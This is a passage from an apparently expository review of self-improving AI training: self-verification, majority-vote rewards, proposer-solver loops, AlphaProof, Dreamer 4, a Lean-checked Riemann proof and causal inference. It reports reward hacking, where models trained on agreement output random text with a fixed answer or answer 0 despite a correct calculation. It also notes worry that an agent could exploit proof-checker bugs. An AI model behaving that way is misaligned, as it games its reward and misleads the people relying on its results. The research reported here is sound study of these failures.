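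The researchers mainly used Gemma 3, a family of Google models. The same model acted as the generator, writing eight solutions to each puzzle, and as the verifier, judging each solution 16 times. With the usual threshold of 60%, a solution counted as good if at least ten verdicts were favourable and as bad if six or fewer were. The researchers discarded the rest. In the comparison runs, a program labelled the solutions using the true answers.

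They then paired good solutions with bad ones and trained the model to prefer the good ones. Their method, direct preference optimisation, lowers

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred solution, y₋ is the other one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, π and π₀ are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2 (about 0.69). With β = 1, doubling the probability of the preferred solution and halving that of the other lowers the loss to about 0.22. The loss doesn't depend on whether the preferred solution is right, so a wrong verdict trains the model towards a mistake.

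In one variant, the verifier also wrote criticisms, and the generator revised its solution for up to four rounds. Each pair then consisted of a solution the verifier had rejected and the revised version it accepted.

The researchers trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. These are the results of one round of training (accuracy in per cent, with the best of four thresholds for the single review):

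| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own judgement, single review | Own judgement, with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion weights | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion weights | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

With a single review, the two larger models each gained about 60% as much from their own judgement as from true answers. Revision raised this to 72% for the 4-billion-weight model and 87% for the 12-billion-weight one. The 87% is the most encouraging result for closed loops, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the run with true answers used only first attempts and so did not benefit from revision. Three of the four thresholds made the smallest model worse than before, and nobody could have picked the best threshold without some true answers.

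The verifier does not have to be very good for this to work. Qi and colleagues gave it 100 solutions, half of them right. The 4-billion-weight model accepted 26 of the right solutions and 21 of the wrong ones, so only 55% of its verdicts were correct. If every accepted solution were paired with every rejected one, the accepted solution would be right and the rejected one wrong in 30% of pairs, and the reverse would be true in 20%. In the rest, both would be right or both wrong. The difference is small, but over many pairs it pushes the model towards right solutions. For the 1-billion-weight model, the figures are 26% and 24%, which helps to explain why it hardly improved.

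Revision also makes some correct solutions wrong. In one round of revision on 100 puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones. The smallest model corrected and spoiled nearly equal numbers of solutions.

Further rounds helped less. One round of training raised the 4-billion-weight model's share of correct verdicts to 72%, but the second round added only 2.6 points and the third only 0.8, bringing puzzle accuracy to 44.1%. Moving on to puzzles with four or five people in the second round worked slightly better, reaching 44.8%. The same schedule reached 53.3% with true answers in both rounds. Qi and colleagues put the usual gap at 8 to 13 points, though the upper figure compares one round of self-judgement with two rounds of true answers. With equal numbers of rounds, the gap was about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

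The timing of the true answers mattered. A model that used its own judgement in the first round and true answers in the second also reached 53.3%, so starting without them did not lower its score. In the opposite order, the best result was 48.0%.

Some of the benefit carried over to puzzles harder than any in the training set. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 4-billion-weight model solved 10.3% before training, 17.5% after one round of training using its own judgement, and 21.4% after one round using true answers. With the two-round schedule, it solved 20.6% using its own judgement and 28.2% using true answers. The 12-billion-weight model improved from 24.4% to 27.5% with revision, slightly more than the 27.0% it reached with true answers.

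Over three rounds, the 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on a single attempt rose by 13 points, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model was therefore probably becoming more reliable at puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Gains were smaller outside the puzzles. After training on a broad collection of reasoning problems, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on GSM8K did not rise. Qi and colleagues suspect that the verifier could not distinguish sound solutions to open-ended problems from plausible but flawed ones. They could not test this directly because the problems had no checkable answers.

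### When agreement becomes the goal

In their experiments, Qi and colleagues fixed the verdicts before each round of training began. A model that keeps judging itself while it trains can also raise its score by changing its outputs to suit the judge.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) showed how this happens with majority voting in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem and, as in TTRL, earned a reward for each one that matched the majority answer, which was recalculated at every training step. The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning that rewarded matches to the correct answer, using three sets of training problems and testing on competition problems outside all three.

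On all three training sets, the self-trained model's peak accuracy was about twice the original model's. On two of the sets, it matched the model trained on true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it matched that model at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH problems once the model had been through them more than twice.

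During the collapse, the reward jumped towards its maximum while accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy maximizes the reward because 32 identical answers always agree. Shafayat and colleagues call it reward hacking, raising a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions with majority voting. The model could still solve some problems, but training had taught it to discard the results. Asked how much sucrose was needed to make a certain solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward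 because all the other attempts also gave 0.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the model's most likely answer to a single question is wrong, that answer will become more common. A worse problem is that a habit of answering 0 can spread from questions the model finds hard to questions it used to get right, because all the questions share one set of weights. If each question behaved separately, those that began with a correct majority would be safe.

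Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted once on every problem, and training used those votes throughout. This was much more stable and about as accurate as voting afresh at each step.
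- **Using easier problems.** Training on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most often prevented reward hacking for three passes through the data. Accuracy came close to that of training on true answers to the whole set.

The second and third remedies need no true answers. The model in training cannot change fixed labels by changing its answers, just as it cannot change an external check. But the labels contain every mistake the original model made, so they prevent the model from gaming its reward without adding knowledge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes further safeguards, such as one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

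### A filter on the questions

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to rewards and too little to which tasks enter the training data. The experiments used a system much like Absolute Zero. Qwen3-4B-Base served as both the proposer, which wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver, which predicted what the program would print.

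An optional filter between the two roles ran each program twice and admitted the task only if the program finished without an error and gave the same output both times. With the filter off, any task in a readable format got through.

The researchers also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for predicting the real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. Under the agreement reward, if 9 of 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of those 9 earned 9/16. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, judged against either the real output or the proposer's own answer. The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid program produces a single whole number. The table gives the share of correct predictions, which before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language.

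| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's standard | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Real output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Real output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Real output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

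With the filter on, agreement worked nearly as well as the real output. In the third row, neither reward used a real output. Without the filter, every Python run ended far below its starting point, even when the solver's reward depended on the real output.

In the Python runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's attempts converged on shared wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, the reward was close to 1 and real accuracy was close to zero. Once all 16 attempts match, each earns the full reward of 1, so the solver has nothing left to learn from, as in R-Zero, and stops improving. Pu and colleagues argue that attempts converge on a wrong answer more easily when a task has no definite answer, because nothing about such a task favours the truth over any other answer the attempts might share.

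Rewarding the solver for predicting a program's real output caused problems when that output varied between runs. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time, so no solver can predict its output reliably. Without a filter to exclude such programs, the proposer wrote more and more of them, because it earned a higher reward when the solver failed.

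Each program in the artificial language always gives the same output, which separates the two causes. Solvers rewarded for matching the real output stayed near their starting accuracy there without a filter. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse, so unpredictable programs can't fully explain their failure.

In Python without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement among its own attempts collapsed faster when the proposer's reward depended on real outputs, which seems paradoxical. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's attempts agree sooner. Results in the artificial language give this explanation little support, because the solver paired with that proposer finished at 0.38, while the one paired with the other proposer finished at 0.18.

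The filter can admit a few failing programs without much visible loss of accuracy. When it admitted 5% of them, accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the agreement reward and real accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 when the filter admitted 20%, but only 0.004 when it admitted 40%. At 40%, a broader average that included other kinds of coding test was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

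The filter in these loops is an external check, so they are not strictly closed. It guarantees that each question has an answer, but it never gives that answer to the solver.

That guarantee may not be enough for longer training. Shafayat and colleagues' competition problems all had definite answers, and agreement still collapsed on the harder set. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps with 128 solver attempts per step, about 90,000 in total. Shafayat and colleagues used 512 attempts per step, and their model made over 200,000 attempts before its accuracy peaked. Pu and colleagues also penalised drift from the starting model ten times as strongly. Their filtered runs may therefore have ended too early for the same failure to appear, though the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

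### Adding true observations

Zenil and colleagues tested a purer case, with no language model in the loop. A hidden rule generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and a search program has to identify it from a list of 11,250 possible rules. Some rules repeat a pattern, for example, and others calculate each digit from earlier ones. The researchers chose 48 target rules and gave the program the first eight digits of each sequence. They then compared three ways of adding one digit in each of 14 cycles:

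| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Rules identified exactly | Average cycles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own current best rule | 0.538 | 2.1% | 14.69 |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 0.990 | 87.5% | 7.25 |
| The true sequence, where the leading rules disagree most | 1.000 | 100% | 5.04 |

(The averages count a rule that the program never identified as taking 15 cycles.)

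Guessing would score about 0.5, so the program learned almost nothing in the closed loop. Yet in all three conditions, the rule it chose perfectly fitted the digits it had accumulated. Suppose two rules fit the first eight digits, but one predicts that the next digit is 1 and the other predicts 0. If the program currently favours the rule that predicts 1, it adds a 1 to its record, which then contradicts the other rule even if that rule was correct.

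The result in the last row is close to what one would expect from arithmetic. If each of the first eight digits halved the list of 11,250 rules, about 44 would remain, and five or six well-chosen digits are enough to single out one of those.

The experiment is less informative about judgement than one would expect from its headline figures. Zenil and colleagues call the source of true digits a verifier, but it supplies new observations rather than judging the program's proposals. The closed loop, by design, never receives these observations. The comparison therefore confirms that agreeing with itself can't teach a system facts that its existing information doesn't determine, which the data-processing inequality already implies. A language model that marks its own answers to puzzles is in a better position, because the puzzle determines the answer and the model only has to find it.

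Written documents can also supply outside information. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model acted as both proposer and solver. The proposer received a passage from one of 20,000 documents, wrote a question about it and took the answer from the passage. The solver had to answer without seeing the passage. As in R-Zero, the proposer received the highest reward for questions of medium difficulty.

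Over 640 training steps, the average scores of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters rose by 5.7 to 11.9 points on tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 35.8% to 44.9%. All four scored higher than when trained with R-Zero, whose proposer has no documents, or with Absolute Zero. The proposer and the solver both improved. A solver saved at step 200 answered 55% of that step's questions correctly but only 35% of the final ones. The final solver answered 85% of the questions from step 200 correctly.

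Bo Liu and colleagues report that the system improved much less without the documents. They attribute the weakness of ungrounded self-play to a build-up of errors in the questions and answers, and to the difficulty of writing challenging questions when the proposer has only the same information as the solver. Documents help with both problems. The model still writes the answer key and can misread a passage, but it has the text to consult. The documents also supply facts that the solver may never have learned, so the gains do not show how much the model could have improved using only its own judgement.

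### Whether larger models close the gap

In these experiments, a system's internal score was a poor guide to whether it was still improving. The reward for agreement rose as accuracy collapsed, and Zenil and colleagues' search program was perfectly consistent but nearly always wrong about the rule. A little outside information often made a large difference, such as a few true digits, a test of whether a program runs, or enough true answers to show when to stop.

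In the experiments, language models gained a good deal from a closed loop before stalling, while the search program gained nothing. This makes sense if the gains come from the generation-verification gap. A pretrained model can often recognise a better answer than the one it would normally give, but the search program already used its eight digits as well as it could.

Qi and colleagues' results suggest that larger models gain more from this gap, at least when they can criticise and revise their work. But other factors matter too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is larger than the 4-billion-weight Gemma model, improved from 17.3% to only 19.4% on the same puzzles using its own judgement, and to 30.6% using true answers. The 12-billion-weight model's near tie also came after a single round. The 4-billion-weight model reached almost the same score after two rounds with true answers, so the larger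 one could probably have scored higher with more such rounds.

Other evidence suggests that size can delay a failure without preventing it. In R-Zero, larger models improved for more rounds before they declined. Wang and colleagues found a rise and then a decline in six methods with a 4-billion-weight model, and they report the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B. An agreement reward can also be gamed at any size, since a model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward. A larger model might take longer to start doing this because more of the problems are easy for it, or it might find the shortcut sooner.

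None of the models trained in these comparisons had more than 12 billion weights. The PaLM model that learned from its own majority answers in 2022 had 540 billion, but it trained on them only once, so this kind of collapse had no time to develop. The tasks were also narrow, mostly puzzles, mathematics and short programs with answers that a computer can compare. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about how well a much stronger model could judge a proof, an essay or an experimental plan.

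Larger models seem to be better judges. Qi and colleagues tested verdicts on 60 Knights and Knaves solutions, using four wordings of the instructions to the verifier. Depending on the wording, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was right 53% to 60% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter one 68% to 90%. The larger model did worst with the wording written specifically for these puzzles, and the researchers could tell only because they had the true answers.

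## Whether a proof checker, a code interpreter or a simulator counts as an environment

The best-known self-improving systems learn from the rules of a game, a code interpreter, a proof checker or a simulator, rather than from judging their own output or acting in the physical world. Silver and Sutton count learning from a proof checker as experience, while Schaul counts the checker as part of a closed system. Both descriptions fit the same kind of system, so each side can cite that system's successes as evidence for its view.

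An environment is usually defined as something that returns observations the agent's own model does not determine, but this definition doesn't settle whether a proof checker counts. A network that proposes a step in a proof can't control the checker's response and often can't predict it. But the response follows from the axioms and the step, so a system with unlimited computing power could compute it in advance.

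It helps to ask three more specific questions:

| Source of the verdict | Can the system change the verdict by changing its opinion? | Does the verdict carry facts about the physical world? | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of a board game | No | No | No, because the rules define who won |
| Code interpreter | No | Only if the program reads something like a clock or a sensor | Rarely about what the program does, but the program may not do what its author meant |
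| Proof checker | No | No | Rarely, through bugs, but the theorem may not be the one people wanted |
| Learned simulator | Not while its weights are frozen, though an agent can exploit its mistakes | Yes, those it picked up from its training data | Often |

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without training on human games. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its play as superhuman.

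Its network takes a position as input and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches by trying out moves on an internal board. It uses the rules to work out each new position and the network to evaluate it, and it explores promising lines more deeply.

Suppose the network gives a 60% probability to capturing a pawn, 30% to a quiet move and 10% to a third move. The search tries 800 continuations and discovers that the capture loses the queen two moves later. It ends up spending 80 continuations on the capture, 680 on the quiet move and 40 on the third. These shares, 10%, 85% and 5%, become the target π that the network learns to match. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules give the result z. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training lowers

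loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. In the example, matching the search would lower the second part from about 1.19 to 0.52. If the network had rated the position at 0.5 and then lost, the first part would be 2.25.

The improved network makes better first guesses, so the next search gets further with the same amount of computation and produces better targets. Unlike a majority vote, a search can reject the move the network rates highest, because it uses the rules to work out what the move leads to. If the network's king is checkmated, the network receives −1 even if it had rated its position as winning.

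AlphaZero's training is all computation. The rules of chess determine the value of every position, and AlphaZero only had to approximate those values well. People supplied the rules, the search procedure and the learning algorithm, none of which changed as the network improved.

### AlphaProof

Hubert and colleagues applied the same approach to mathematics in AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean. The state is what the proof has established and the goals that remain. An action is a tactic, a line of text that tells Lean how to proceed. One tactic shown in the paper introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, the key step in the classic proof that there is no largest prime. Lean tries to carry out the tactic and returns the new state.

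The agent loses 1 point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score better. When a proof splits into separate goals, only the longest branch counts. If one goal takes three more tactics and the other takes five, the score from that point is −5, not −8.

AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems to practice on, because mathematics has no single starting position as chess does. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones, since it could translate one problem in many ways. Even a mistranslation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever the formal version stated, and Lean would check the attempt.

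Before reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's network, with 3 billion weights, learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

During this last stage, AlphaProof solved a growing share of problems it had not trained on. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. Training had therefore changed the weights so that the model needed less search to solve problems.

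For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each one, such as simpler or more general versions. With this training, it solved another 15% of the problems in two test sets, beyond those solved by a search that used 12 TPU-hours per problem.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. It had advantages over the contestants. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

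### Absolute Zero

AlphaProof's problems came from people, at least originally. In *Absolute Zero*, the model writes its own, and a Python interpreter supplies the answers. Every task concerns a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The model can turn this into three kinds of task:

- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
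- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
- **Induction.** Given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also gives the right outputs for pairs the solver has not seen.

The interpreter screens the proposed programs with the same kind of filter that Pu and colleagues tested, and also rejects any that use certain packages that could damage the system. For the tasks that remain, the proposer's reward is

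1 − the solver's success rate

except that it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver succeeds one time in eight, the proposer earns 0.875.

R-Zero could not safely reward such hard problems because its labels came from a vote among the solver's own answers. The interpreter's output is a correct label even when the solver gets most of its answers wrong.

The only example people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows average scores in per cent before and after training:

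| Starting model | Programming, before | Programming, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

The 7-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on problems from people. Mathematics scores rose the most, although none of the training tasks were mathematics problems. The training may have drawn out mathematical ability that these models already had from pretraining. The much smaller gain for Llama fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

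*Absolute Zero* calls the interpreter a "grounded environment" and compares learning from it to the way people learn by interacting with the world. This overstates the similarity, because the interpreter only computes the results of programs the model wrote. Those results can correct the model's mistakes about programs, but they contain no information about, for example, delivery depots.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

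A proof checker can also establish that a result is correct when nobody can read the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, or over 250,000 pages according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach early on, but says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Two days after the release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody yet understood the proof.

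By then, mathematicians already knew it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. **Is the statement right?** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had checked. Alpöge therefore could not have worded it to suit his proof.
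2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules and no errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

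The number of checkers matters because any one could contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people briefly found more of them in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but wrote a checker called con-leche partly in response to this worry. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, which assumes set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

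A more common problem is that the checked theorem isn't the one people care about. The account theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, quotes Buzzard's count of the results OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the code may be correct.

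A checker establishes correctness but doesn't determine which question to work on. Bernhard Riemann posed this one in 1859, other mathematicians wrote it into Mathlib, and Alpöge decided to work on it. Lean would also have accepted 17 million lines proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on. The checker provided a reliable way to tell a real proof from text that merely looks like one. Zenil and colleagues argue that such checks become more important as models make candidate proofs, programs and designs easier to produce.

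### Practising inside a learned simulator

People wrote the rules of chess, Python and Lean, but nobody can write down all the rules of a kitchen or a factory. A model can instead learn to imitate such a place from recordings. A system that predicts how a situation will change, often in response to actions, is called a world model, and an agent can practise inside one.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe, learned this way to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The goal was to collect a diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three stages:

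1. A network learned to predict the next frame of video from 2,541 hours of play by paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool, and to predict when a task had succeeded.
3. The agent practised in imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose an action, the network generated the next frames, and so on. Reinforcement learning made actions more likely if they led to more predicted reward than the agent had expected, and less likely if they led to less.

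In this third stage, one network supplied the world, the actions and the rewards. That comes close to a closed loop, with the danger that the agent would learn to imagine success. To reduce this risk, Hafner and colleagues froze the main network and trained only the small parts that choose actions and estimate future rewards, so the agent couldn't change how the simulated world worked. They also prevented the predicted video from depending directly on the agent's task. Otherwise the network might have predicted a diamond simply because the agent was looking for one. A penalty kept the agent's behaviour fairly close to that of the human players.

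Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3 that only imitated the human players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 did better after practising in imagination than after imitation alone, and the gain was larger for harder goals.

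Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only 0.7% of attempts, but it was the first agent to do so without learning from its own play in the real game. An earlier version had found them without human recordings, but it needed 100 million steps in the game, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Dreamer 4 used recordings of people playing instead. Learning from recordings would be valuable for robots, because a half-trained robot can break things.

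The simulator also made mistakes. A person who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, could complete 14. The best of the earlier Minecraft simulators allowed five and tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's simulator could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. An agent that practises there can learn to rely on such errors, and the problem may not show until it plays the real game.

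### Worlds that models generate

Ren and colleagues distinguish environments that give real feedback on a task from simulated stand-ins. Generative models can now produce many different stand-ins, such as the worlds that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates for users to explore. Hafner and colleagues noted in 2025 that Genie 3 still had trouble reproducing the exact physics of objects and let users only move the camera and press a single general "interact" button.

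SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent from 2025, first learned from recordings of people playing video games. It then practised in Genie 3's worlds, where a Gemini model set tasks and scored its attempts. DreamGym, also from 2025, trains agents for tasks such as using websites, with a language model generating what the site might return after each action. DreamGym starts with records of real interactions, and agents can continue training on the real task afterwards. Generated experience therefore reduces both systems' need for real interaction without removing it.

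A simulator can also be an ordinary program that a language model writes. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), models write programs that represent causes and effects. One such program might specify how a drug affects a protein and how the protein affects a tumour. Running the program with one change then answers questions like "How big would the tumour have been if the patient had taken the drug?" Nobody can observe that answer directly, because the same patient can't both take the drug and go without it.

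Most of the training programs used meaningless four-letter names for their variables, so they contained no medical facts. Training on them still made models better at reasoning about causes in unseen medical examples. A model also improved by training on simulators it had written, though Astorga and colleagues tested only one round of this.

A code interpreter always runs a program correctly as written, but the program may misrepresent the medicine it is meant to encode. Astorga and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn a standard scale for stroke severity into a program. The model produced a faithful version in 52 of 100 attempts when it worked step by step, compared with 20 when it tried to write the whole program at once. Running an unfaithful version would give clear and repeatable but wrong answers about the scale.

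### Two readings of the same results

If an environment is anything that responds to a system's actions in a way the system can't control, most of these systems support the claim that improvement requires one. AlphaProof enters a tactic, receives the result and uses it to choose the next tactic. Hubert and colleagues describe it as learning from "grounded experience". Under this definition, even Dreamer 4 depends on an environment, because people had to play the real game before the model could learn to simulate it.

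If acting means finding out something that calculation could not reveal, the same results are evidence that models can improve without acting. AlphaZero, AlphaProof and Absolute Zero improved by working out the consequences of rules that people had written down. Sutton's concession that mathematics is different also supports this conclusion, as does at least the last stage of Dreamer 4, in which the agent improved beyond imitation without making new observations.

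Whether a proof checker, a code interpreter or a simulator counts as an environment depends on how one defines "environment". Under any of the definitions, a model can make large, lasting gains without observing anything new about the physical world. The claim that a system needs a body, or at least a connection to the outside world, to improve is therefore wrong for games, mathematics and programming.

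Unlike R-Zero's majority vote, the verdicts used to train AlphaZero, AlphaProof and Absolute Zero stayed correct as the model changed. These systems therefore do not show that a model can improve as much by relying on its own judgement. A proof checker is separate from the model's opinion, even if it is only computation. Dreamer 4 is a harder case because its rewards came from its own network. Freezing that network kept the agent from changing how it was scored, but also preserved every mistake the network had learned from the recordings.

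Under either reading, a model can't learn from practice what the rules or recordings don't determine. If Minecraft's developers changed the recipe for an iron pickaxe, Dreamer 4 could practise inside its learned world model for years and still use the old recipe.

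## Whether records of the world can teach what actions would cause

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings that included the players' mouse and keyboard actions, so it could learn what each action did. Most records are less helpful. A hospital's files may show that patients who took a drug recovered more often than others, but not whether the drug was the reason. Some critics of language models therefore argue that a system trained on records can learn which things occur together but never what its own actions would cause.

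### The same records from different causes

Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records took a drug. Half of them recovered, and so did half of the patients who didn't take it. The drug seems to do nothing. But Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe two systems that would both produce these records. In system 1, the drug has no effect and recovery is as random as a coin toss. In system 2, there are four equally common types of patient:

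| Type | Takes the drug unprompted? | Outcome in the records | Outcome if a doctor gives everyone the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No recovery | No recovery |
| B | No | No recovery | Recovery |
| C | No | Recovery | Recovery |
| D | Yes | Recovery | Recovery |

The drug would cure type B, but those patients never take it of their own accord, so the records contain no sign of this. Adding a million more patients wouldn't help, because both systems produce the same frequencies. The standard notation separates seeing from doing:

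P(recovery | drug) = 1/2 in both systems

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 1/2 in system 1 and 3/4 in system 2

Here "do" means that somebody sets the variable by hand, overriding whatever normally determines it.

Records can also suggest the opposite of the truth. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest. Doctors mostly gave it to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have.

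An analyst who knew how the doctors decided could get the right answer from the same records. If they considered only blood pressure and otherwise chose at random, then treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure are comparable. About 24% of patients had high blood pressure, and everyone in that group who took the drug survived. In the other 76%, only about 1.6% of those who took it survived. If everyone took the drug, the share of survivors would therefore be

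0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25

An experiment would have found the same result. The analyst needed to know how the doctors decided, the one fact about causes that could not be learned from the frequencies alone.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such examples are typical. They distinguish three levels of question: what goes with what, what would happen if somebody acted, and what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Under their causal hierarchy theorem, complete answers at one level leave questions open at the next for almost every system of causes. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. Between the first two levels there are no exceptions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows.

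The missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) considers a learner who knows every observed frequency in a simple system of n variables. To specify what every action would do, the learner can need an additional amount of information that grows with n², so ten times as many variables can require a hundred times as much.

The theorem assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. Most importantly, it assumes the learner knows nothing about the system except the data. Under these conditions, no amount of data or computing power can close the gap. But the theorem doesn't rule out combining frequencies with causal knowledge, as the analyst did, and the text that language models train on contains a lot of that knowledge, including reports of experiments.

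(Experiments have a limit too. If a trial finds that half the patients survive with or without a drug, the drug may do nothing, or it may save half of them and kill the other half.)

### A model that takes its own guess as evidence

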